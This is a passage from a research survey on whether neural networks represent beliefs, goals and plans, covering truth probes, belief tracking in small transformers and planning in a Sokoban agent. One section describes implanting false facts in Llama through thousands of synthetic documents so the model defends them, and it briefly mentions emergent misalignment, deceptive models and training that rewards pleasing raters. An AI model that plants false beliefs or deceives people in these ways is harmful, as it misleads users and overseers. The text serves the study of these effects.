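Designs that carry a state forward from token to token differed widely in how closely they followed Bayes' rule on the hidden Markov task. Mamba had an average error of 0.024 bits, about half that of the transformer in the same comparison. The LSTM had an error of 0.41 bits, no better than a network with neither attention nor a carried state. It did well on the secret codes, where it only had to keep track of which symbols had appeared.

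### Separate beliefs about separate things

The number of joint possibilities grows quickly when a process has several hidden parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five processes side by side, each with three dimensions of hidden state, and combined their outputs into single tokens. A joint belief about all five takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to represent, while five separate beliefs take two each, or ten in total.

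About 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the trained transformer's activations. The transformer represented the five beliefs in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, although nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five processes. Larger networks did the same, even though they had more than enough dimensions to represent the joint belief.

Keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information as long as the processes are independent given the tokens. The researchers broke this condition by sometimes replacing a token with a random one. A token that is implausible under the first process is more likely to be random, so an ideal observer should also give it less weight when updating its belief about the second. The observer can no longer update the five beliefs exactly from those beliefs and the new token alone, because the correct update also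 depends on how the beliefs are correlated.

Even so, the networks first learned a representation with about ten dimensions. When a fifth of the tokens were random, they stayed close to that representation throughout training. With more noise, they later added dimensions and predicted better. Bayes' rule alone gives no reason to expect the less accurate representation to come first.

### A hidden variable planted in text

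In all these experiments, the hidden process produces all of the network's input. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, instead added one known variable to text that otherwise reads fairly normally. A language model wrote the text while a program pushed the model's activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions formed a ring, and at each token the program kept the same direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours.

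Jerpelea trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on 400,000 of these documents. An ideal observer who knew the ring, and how each direction changed the probabilities of words, would identify the current direction 76 per cent of the time. A linear probe of the new network identified it 58 per cent of the time and accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs.

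Much of this came from recognising the words that each direction favoured. A probe of a control network, trained on text in which the program could jump from any direction to any other, still accounted for 41 per cent of the variation on the original documents. The remaining 8 points probably come from knowing the ring. The two networks did equally well before the first change of direction in a document, when knowing the ring gives no advantage.

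The network's average activations for the eight directions also lay partly on a ring. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted best, but in the control networks it fitted no better than average. Jerpelea did not intervene on any of these representations, so we don't know whether the network uses them.

### Changing the belief

The original Mess3 study had the same gap. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) filled it in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using the same network. They changed its activations so that a probe would read a different belief, then checked whether the network's next-letter predictions changed to match. They compared ordinary linear regression, which the original study used, with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and with distributed alignment search, which learns directions from the effects of swaps.

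| Method | Error in reading beliefs | Error in predictions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.21 |
| ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe read the beliefs most accurately by far, but changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect. The other two methods, though less accurate, found directions that the network uses.

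The explanation is in how regression sets its weights. If we describe the activations by their uncorrelated directions of variation, each direction gets the weight

covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty),

and ordinary regression has a penalty of 0. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.0005. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.5 and 5, so the probe relies mostly on a direction that hardly varies. With a penalty of 0.01, the weights are about 0.5 and 0.05. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance had more than 90 per cent of the ordinary probe's weight.

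Testing the probe on new sequences would not have revealed the problem, because the ordinary probe still read beliefs better on them. Emneby and colleagues needed interventions even to choose the ridge regression penalty, and they have no proof that the method will find the right directions in other networks.

Their result confirms, with two limitations, that the Mess3 network uses something very like the correct belief. They changed the activations just before the network's output, too late to affect how it responds to later letters. Each belief about Mess3 also gives a different prediction for the next letter, so changing one always changes the other. Changing activations in an earlier layer of the network for the three-bit process could separate the two, because many of that process's belief states give the same prediction.

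Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained 15 small transformers on processes with four hidden states. Depending on the process, the states were easy, moderately hard or very hard to distinguish using the tokens. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs fairly well at every difficulty. But they did about as well on an untrained transformer, and about as well or better when given only the last four tokens. The probes' success was therefore no evidence that the networks had learned to represent beliefs.

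Interventions were more informative. X replaced activations with ones from other sequences, taken from either the same apparent state or a different one. When the states were easy to tell apart, replacements from a different state changed the predictions much more than replacements from the same state. In the hardest case this difference was about a hundred times smaller. Inserting the average activation for a chosen state moved the predictions towards those for that state in the two easier cases, but in the hardest case the average for the wrong state worked almost as well.

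### From artificial data to large models

Shai and colleagues' 2024 experiments used processes with at most five hidden states and three tokens, whereas a language model's vocabulary can have more than 50,000 tokens. Even for a board game, a full probability distribution over positions would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A large network would have to compress its beliefs, for example by keeping separate beliefs about separate things.

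Dai and colleagues gave sequences from 75 hidden Markov models to 12 existing language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, without training them further. As the sequences got longer, the language models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who knew the process that generated the sequence. However, no single algorithm matched the predictions for every process and length. Interventions showed that simple linear representations affected the predictions, but these representations varied with the process. Some earlier layers also contained relevant information that later layers did not use. Bayes' rule may therefore describe a large model's predictions well even when the model uses different methods for different processes.

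These sequences were still artificial, though the models were not trained on them. Jerpelea's documents are closer to ordinary text, and the match with the correct beliefs was much less close there than in Mess3. The test may be partly responsible, because the ideal observer knew exactly how each direction affected the writer's choice of words, while the network had to learn this from the documents alone.

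## 2022 to 2026: Beliefs in large language models

Researchers looking for beliefs in large language models started with sentences they knew to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France". If a model's activations differ consistently between true and false sentences, that difference might encode the model's beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject some critics' view that a system built to predict the next word couldn't have beliefs. They argue that this view confuses a system's task with how it performs that task. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, yet people came to track the truth about many things. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text.

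### Truth probes

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched activations for a quantity that behaves as a belief should, for example by assigning probabilities that add up to 1 to a sentence and its negation. A year later Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used labelled sentences to train a probe that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy.

Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's data contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, close to chance. This happened even with probes trained on other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues' method also proved fragile on negated sentences.

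In any set of settled facts, many properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe trained on those facts could have learned any of these properties instead of truth. The properties differ from truth on disputed questions, such as whether humans have free will, but researchers can't train on those questions because nobody can supply agreed labels. Searching for consistency doesn't help much either, because all the sentences that are true in some imaginary world are also consistent with one another.

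In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in a language model's activations that separated true statements from false ones. They changed activations along these directions to see whether the model's verdicts on statements changed too. But the direction for sentences about cities was different from the direction for negated sentences about cities.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that no single test would identify a belief, and proposed four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

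| Standard | Requirement | What it rules out | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy | mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer | a signal too unreliable to explain the model's success | "true and easy to verify online" |
| coherence | logically consistent, and the same however one phrases the sentence | a signal that depends on wording | "true in some imaginary world" |
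| uniformity | one method of decoding works for every subject | separate signals for cities and for numbers | "sounds like an encyclopedia" |
| use | the model relies on it as it would on a belief | information the model stores but ignores | a representation of what the user wants to hear |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy as a starting point, even though beliefs can be false. Someone learning an unknown language similarly starts by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Once a method works on obvious truths, researchers can use it to look for the model's mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model trained on most of the internet should accept.

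Coherence also covers combinations of sentences. If a method finds a belief that Paris is in France and another that Proust was French, it should also find a belief that both are true. Uniformity is partly for the observer's convenience. A model that marked truth with a positive number for cities and a negative number for plants would still track the truth, but the observer would need a separate decoder for each subject.

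To test whether a model uses a belief, we could push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, then ask it what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the belief. However, an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but say different things, so we can't predict how changing a belief will affect a model's answers without knowing what the model is trying to do.

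None of the four standards concerns change over time, so none resembles the consistency equation. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss whether beliefs should also update properly but leave the question open, partly because probing methods were too immature.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Even a perfect truth probe would detect only one kind of attitude. Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which identifies its attitudes to whole propositions. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we know which proposition the system represents, we still have to find out whether it is a goal, a belief or a supposition.

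Sparse autoencoders illustrate the gap between representing a thing and representing a claim about it. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, in the hope that each number will stand for one thing. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied one with 34 million units to Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. The unit appears to represent the bridge, but it doesn't represent any claim about it. Another unit was active when the model flattered people. As Chalmers points out, one can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery, so that unit may correspond to a trait rather than a concept.

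Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running list of a system's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The list can't be complete, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so he suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or important.

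Existing methods cover parts of this. Jiahai Feng and colleagues built probes that detect names and countries in a model's activations, and another that detects which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can read out a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy", but they find only the kinds of proposition they were designed to find. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but didn't name it when asked about towers in Rome. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, including goals and probabilities, but it can omit or misstate the real causes of an answer.

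### Inner representations or rational behaviour

Interpretationists such as Dennett ask only whether beliefs and desires predict what a system does, so they don't think we need to examine its internal state. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes a purely behavioural approach and treats a belief as a consistent pattern in a model's answers. For example, a model that answers that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird should also answer that blackbirds have wings.

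In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) object that this leaves out how the answers come about. In a thin sense, a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. In the sense we usually apply to people, its behaviour must also arise in the right way from states that represent the world. We can learn facts from a dictionary, or about wildlife from tracks in the snow, without supposing that the dictionary or the snow knows anything.

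Hofweber and colleagues also argue that a state must do more than represent the world to be a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, but imagining that one is a head chef is not defective merely because one isn't. In a model that has only learned to predict text, the function of an internal state is to improve the predictions. If many of the texts repeat a myth, a state that represents the myth as true may serve that function perfectly. They conclude that such a model may have no beliefs, however well it represents the world. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give its states a new function and thereby make them beliefs.

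By this argument, whether a state is a belief depends partly on its history, as in Virgo and colleagues' suggestion to use a designer's intention to choose between interpretations. It also depends on what the training actually rewarded. Human raters reward answers that seem true to them, so training could instead favour states that help the model please them.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about a particular model. Ward and colleagues found that models from the Mistral family were about equally accurate and coherent before and after training to follow instructions. A behavioural account therefore gives equal grounds for attributing beliefs to both versions. Hofweber and colleagues could deny that the earlier version has beliefs, and could say the same of the later one if its extra training didn't reward truth.

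Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking for an identifiable inner representation of belief in language models, though they don't claim that belief always requires one. Their reason is that the behavioural evidence was limited in 2024. Researchers can't pay a model for winning a bet, and its only actions then were words, but they can read and alter every activation. Later studies have used both behavioural and internal evidence.

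### Implanting false facts

Researchers can study belief in language models by creating new beliefs in them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Some were plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others were subtle errors about technology. The most extreme, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

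They compared three methods. One stated the fact in a persuasive prompt, and another edited the weights directly. The third trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the fact were true, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

To see how far a belief spread, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on it indirectly. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to program a smart oven, discuss safety in bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on documents generally used the false facts in such tasks, but directly edited models mostly did not.

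The two successful methods differed in how often models kept the fact when challenged. The researchers either told a model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, or had another model argue with it for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it, except for some of the most absurd claims, and extra reasoning made little difference. One model used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. By the coherence standard, that model is a poor candidate for having a single belief about gravity.

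A standard truth probe classified most implanted facts as true, and the facts they had replaced as false, whether the model had learned the implanted facts from a prompt or from documents. It therefore failed to distinguish the beliefs that changed in the pressure tests from those that persisted.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model. They combined these with 20 facts they hadn't implanted, trained a probe on 59 of the 60, and tested it on the last. For facts implanted by documents, the probe detected most of the false ones, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a fact, because the artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may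 have detected a trace of that.

### Role-play

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny knowing about DNA. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such role-playing changes what the model represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each, they wrote 120 false claims that the person would have accepted, such as that light travels through an aether, and matching false claims that the person would have rejected.

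After each kind of training, they fitted a new truth probe and scaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also presented a claim as something the model had said, then challenged it by saying that many experts disagreed. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defends them when challenged | Reasons from them |
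|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| full character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Models that had learned from 300 answers gave the right identity 98 per cent of the time, but hardly represented the character's false beliefs as true. They often withdrew a claim while staying in character. When a claim is true today and was also accepted in the character's time, they defended it 65 per cent of the time, so the withdrawals weren't due to giving up everything under pressure.

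Full character training used a written account of the person's outlook, examples that favoured answers in character, and self-descriptions. It made the models more committed and made them deny modern truths more often. The last row is for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material makes a model behave badly in general. Its shift of 0.28 is for claims such as denials of historical atrocities, so the rows cover different statements.

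Character training led models to defend false claims at least as much as emergent misalignment did, but it shifted the probe's scores less than half as much. In the role-playing models, probe scores were weakly correlated with defence of the claims (0.21), and the correlation was positive for 14 of the 15 characters. These models defended claims about 7 per cent of the time when the probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27 per cent of the time when it was one standard deviation above. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds instead of to belief.

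### Competing answers

Probes show what a model represents but not whether that representation affects its behavior. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tracked two competing answers in a model's activations while it reasoned. For example, they might tell the model that the capital of France is New York, ask it for the capital, and then track "Paris" and "New York".

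They read an activation by copying it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checking which city the model then described. An answer's dominance is the share of examined activations that yield it. In Gemma 3 27B, the true answer's dominance minus the false answer's had a median of 0.45 when nobody had suggested a false answer. The median was −0.22 when the prompt attributed the false answer to an anonymous Reddit post, and −0.40 when it cited the Encyclopaedia Britannica. In Llama, the difference changed in the same directions but remained in favour of the true answer.

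The researchers then amplified the activation for the answer that the model had not chosen. On the factual questions, the relative likelihood of the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Unrelated activations had no similar effect.

This is good evidence that the representations guide the answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation with that role, whether or not the model takes it to be true. In Chalmers's terms, though, they detected the concept of New York, not the proposition that it is the capital of France. A model that was humouring the user could show the same pattern. To distinguish a belief from a command, we would need to see the inserted state lead to different actions under different goals, as with the robot at the door.

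They also found some sign of what McCarthy called introspective beliefs. After seeing labelled examples, the models classified the dominance of their own answers as low, medium or high with 42 to 54 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Each model was more accurate on its own activations than on the other model's.

### Separate heads for the world and for James

A model also has to distinguish its own beliefs about the world from the beliefs it attributes to other people. If a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, the model should still answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is, but "Los Angeles" when asked where James thinks it is. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanist* that many models confuse the two questions. Their AI research agent, which designs and runs its own experiments, looked for the attention heads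 responsible in Pythia-1B, a small model with published checkpoints from throughout its training.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy about the world | Accuracy about James's belief |
|---|---|---|
| one head in layer 4 | 71% | falls from 86% to 34% |
| three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | falls from 78% to 21% | rises to 100% |

Switching off random heads had little effect, and neither intervention much reduced the model's general ability to predict text. The agent found a similar division in the OLMo family of models. Pythia learned to report James's belief early in training, but took longer to learn to answer questions about the world correctly despite that belief.

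The rise to 100 per cent suggests that the three later heads may suppress an answer copied from the prompt, since a model that simply repeated the city it had just read would always be right about James and wrong about the world. If so, the heads need not store the fact about New Jersey themselves. The experiment separates two uses of information, but it doesn't locate the model's own belief about the final.

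### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the behavioural account quantitatively in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, could predict everything a model says and decides about an uncertain event. If it can, an observer can treat z as the model's degree of belief.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or whether the average result of a survey experiment would be higher in condition A than in condition B. For each case, they collected 16 outputs from each of nine models:

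- a probability, a five-point rating of likelihood, and a choice among five ranges of probability
- one plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient
- four decisions with a stated probability threshold
- four decisions about whether to accept a bet
- four decisions with stated costs for the two kinds of error.

The last three groups match one another. A bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking if the probability of illness is above 20 per cent. The same threshold applies to screening if missing an illness is four times as bad as a needless screening.

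If an observer could use any rule to get from z to the outputs, one number could encode any behaviour at all, just as unrestricted alignments let any algorithm fit a network. Smolin and Wilder therefore required stated probabilities to average z, and gave each yes-or-no decision the rule

log(P(yes) / P(no)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z)), with β above 0.

A higher belief then always makes "yes" more likely, and β measures how sharply the model switches from "no" to "yes". If β is 4 and the model is equally likely to say "yes" or "no" when z is 0.2, it will say "yes" about 4 per cent of the time when z is 0.1 and about 90 per cent when z is 0.3.

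They fitted these rules on some cases and tested them on others. In each new case, they inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in those models' outputs.

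Less capable models scored much lower. Their chance of saying yes rose with z, but weakly and with a lot of noise, whereas the strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed threshold. When Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions of a kind, or in a domain, that they had left out of the fitting, the strongest models remained highly predictable but the weaker ones became much less so.

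Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions, and neither did more flexible rules. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance that the other outputs gave together. One can therefore learn most of what z contains by asking these models for a probability.

This strongly supports using beliefs to predict what such models do. Smolin and Wilder accept that it doesn't satisfy someone who requires more than prediction. A medical calculator that computes one risk score and compares it with various thresholds would pass their test perfectly. An interpretationist can say that the calculator has a very simple belief, as McCarthy said of the thermostat. Hofweber and colleagues would ask whether its score represents anything and what makes the score correct.

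### Incoherent probabilities and contrary actions

Other researchers have found less consistency in language models' beliefs. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported in 2024 that models' probability judgments were incoherent. In 2025 Arka Pal and colleagues found that models' stated confidence did not match their actions, and in 2026 Chacha Chen and colleagues reported that models are not consistently Bayesian.

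The findings about probabilities are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. All 16 of their outputs for each case concern the same event, so z describes one belief at a time. A model could give a probability of 0.7 to a patient being ill and 0.5 to the same patient being well, which is incoherent, and still act on each number in a perfectly predictable way. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the study tests whether a belief stays consistent across different ways of asking about it, but not whether beliefs in different propositions are coherent with each other.

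The study found contradictions between words and actions, mainly in the weaker models. For example, a model might assign an event a probability of 60 per cent but refuse a bet at two to one, which is worth taking at any probability above 33 per cent. The refusal is predictable if the model always requires a probability of at least 70 per cent before it bets. Weaker models often had a higher threshold for bets than for equivalent decisions described in other words. This could reflect a stable belief combined with either a dislike of betting or a failure to follow the instructions. These differences were largely absent in the strongest models.

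### Whose belief is it?

A belief could belong to the base model (the trained weights that every conversation shares), to one running instance (the weights together with the text they are processing), or to a persona such as Darwin. Which one holds the belief matters for prediction, because the same weights can produce different verdicts on the same patient in two conversations.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's probabilities depend on the reasoning that precedes them, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each domain, a model wrote five separate passages of reasoning without giving a number. The researchers then drew five independent probabilities from each passage. The passage typically accounted for about half the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case, whereas it should have made no difference if beliefs depended only on the weights.

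Instances were not independent of one another either. Outputs that followed one passage still helped predict outputs that followed a different passage about the same case, though usually less well than outputs from the same passage did. It therefore makes sense to ascribe what the outputs share across passages to the model and the rest to the instance. The proportions presumably depend on the question. Every instance should agree about the capital of France, but an instance's answer about who is a werewolf should depend more on its reasoning.

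In Chalmers's terms, the instances share dispositional beliefs, and each works out its own occurrent ones. Training on artificial documents changes the weights, so the implanted fact carries over into every later conversation, whereas a fact given in a prompt lasts only while the prompt is in context.

Personas are harder to classify. One could say that the Darwin persona believes in the aether and the model doesn't. Probe results shifted only slightly after light training, which supports the claim that the model doesn't believe in it. But the persona tended to give up the aether when challenged, so even its behaviour showed only a weak belief. After full character training, the persona defended such claims and the model's truth representation also shifted, which leaves less reason to treat the character's beliefs as a performance. In a separate 2025 paper, Chalmers makes a related distinction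 between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised it.

### Connecting inner states with behaviour

Internal and behavioural evidence agree best for the plausible facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted through documents. The models applied these facts, defended them and represented them much as they represented real knowledge. Sturgeon and colleagues found weaker agreement for individual claims. In some cases the two kinds of evidence disagreed. On Sturgeon and colleagues' probe, some false statements that the misaligned models defended strongly had barely moved towards "true". Conversely, a probe classified some facts implanted by prompts as true, but the models abandoned them when questioned.

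Most of these comparisons are correlations. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues changed the answers by intervening on representations, and Wang and colleagues changed them by intervening on attention heads, but both studies covered a narrow set of questions. None of these studies tested whether an inserted belief would update correctly on new evidence, which can be tested in a small network whose correct beliefs are known.

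Smolin and Wilder studied only their models' behaviour, but they suggest that a precise account of behaviour can tell others what to look for inside a model. Most of the models they tested have published weights, so researchers could search the activations for a candidate for z. They could record its value while the model considers a patient who probably has kidney disease, then insert that value while the model considers a healthy patient. If the representation is the belief that z describes, the stated probability should rise and the model should become more willing to screen the patient and accept the bets, each by the amount that the fitted rules predict. If only the stated probability changes, the researchers will have found the source of the model's report but not of its decisions.

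## 2023 to 2026: Goals and plans inside trained agents

When Smolin and Wilder offered language models bets, they stated the payoffs, so they could attribute differences in the models' choices mostly to belief. When nobody has stated an agent's goals, an observer has to infer its beliefs and desires together. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined each attitude in terms of the other. To desire that P is to be inclined to act in ways that would bring P about if one's beliefs were true. To believe that P is to be inclined to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P were true. The same behaviour therefore fits many combinations of belief and desire.

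Some agents store their goals in words. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, where each resident is a language model with a text file of memories, goals and plans. One resident had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party in its file, and it invited the others and asked what they would like to do there. We can find that goal by reading the file, but a network that has learned from rewards alone has none to read.

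A state variable in a trained network is a good candidate for a goal or an intention if it represents an outcome or a future action, it persists while the agent acts, and changing it makes the agent behave as the new goal or plan would require. If we change a robot's goal from the office to the charger, it should find its way to the charger from wherever it is. A variable that only made the robot turn left would be more like a command.

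### Cheese in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for goals in a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, to predict where the network would go, and they were right in 82 per cent of mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71 per cent. They concluded that the network has more than one goal and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

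The activations about halfway through the network form 128 grids that correspond to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. When the researchers set a single activation in one grid to a high value, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

They also copied all 11 grids from other mazes and checked the agent's move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The preferred move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably than editing the grids did, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

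These edits changed where the agent went, but it is unclear whether they changed a goal or a belief. The agent might have gone to the marked place because its goal was now to get there, or because it still wanted cheese and now believed the cheese was there. Researchers could test this by making the same edits in a network trained to fetch cheese in some mazes and avoid it in others. In the mazes where it avoids cheese, the agent should stay away from the marked place if the edit changed its belief about where the cheese is, but go there if the edit gave it a new goal. The grids also depend only on the current picture of the maze, so the network doesn't have to remember where it is going.

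### Reading a plan in Sokoban

A plan is easier to tell apart from a belief about the present scene, because it concerns moves the agent hasn't made yet. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent on a grid has to push boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban using only rewards. They gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure, but it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. The network runs through its three layers three times for every move, and each pass is called a tick. Every layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board and carries them from one tick to the next.

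Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a network of this design. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". Each probe was given only one layer's 32 numbers for that square, yet it did far better than a probe given the board itself.

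The predicted pushes form paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Bush and colleagues watched several of these paths grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the network first chose an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 levels, the probes' predictions improved over the 15 extra ticks, although the board did not change.

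Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used harder levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, even though each step carries a small penalty. While it circled, its plan improved about 60 per cent faster than at comparable times. When the researchers gave the agent six steps to wait at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The network therefore seems to have learned to walk in circles to gain time for planning.

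### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction for the first move along the long route at its start. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of the same size in random directions.

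| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Random edit | Agent pushes the box the long way | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Unlike the light on the robot's back, these representations affect what the agent does, but the agent doesn't always follow them. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that editing the planned direction of a box usually had no effect if the new push would obviously trap the box. Their edits produced the chosen push 49 per cent of the time on average. In 83 per cent of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked.

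A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that one can read the plan without probes. The 32 numbers for each square in each layer make 96 channels in total, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

To test whether the network relies on remembering the plan, the researchers erased what the plan channels had carried over from earlier and let the network recompute them from the latest view of the board. The share of levels it solved fell by 58 per cent. It fell by 41 per cent when they erased only 37 plan channels, chosen at random, and by 11 per cent when they erased the 37 other channels. The Sokoban plan therefore meets all three conditions: it represents future actions, its persistence affects performance,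 and altering it changes the agent's actions.

The researchers could also see from the network's weights how it builds a plan. If a box is due to move right from one square, certain weights raise the value for "right" at the square it would be pushed to. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the path and erase it, which allows another route to form. The theorem of Richens and colleagues left open whether a capable agent uses a model of its environment. This network's weights contain part of a model of the game, and the network uses it to plan.

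The desire is harder to locate. Paths start at targets because of fixed weights, so the network's wish to put boxes on targets, if it has one, lies mainly in those weights and not in a variable that changes during play. The network also prefers short routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the plan channels don't reflect a route's length. Paths grow by a few squares per tick, so a short path usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses its rivals. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The mechanism therefore doesn't compare numbers of steps. Since training deducts 0.1 points per step, an observer might still explain the preference for short routes by a desire to save steps, and that explanation predicts the agent's usual choices.

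### Is the plan an intention?

An intention in Bratman's sense also requires commitment, and parts of the Sokoban network seem to commit it to one plan. If a box can reach its target equally well by going right then down or down then right, the channels for the two directions inhibit each other, and the one with the slightly higher value soon suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between these channels, both routes stayed active.

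The network can also store a decision for later. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one after the other, a separate group of long-term channels stores the second move until the first is finished. The parcel robot would need something like this if it intended to recharge after its delivery.

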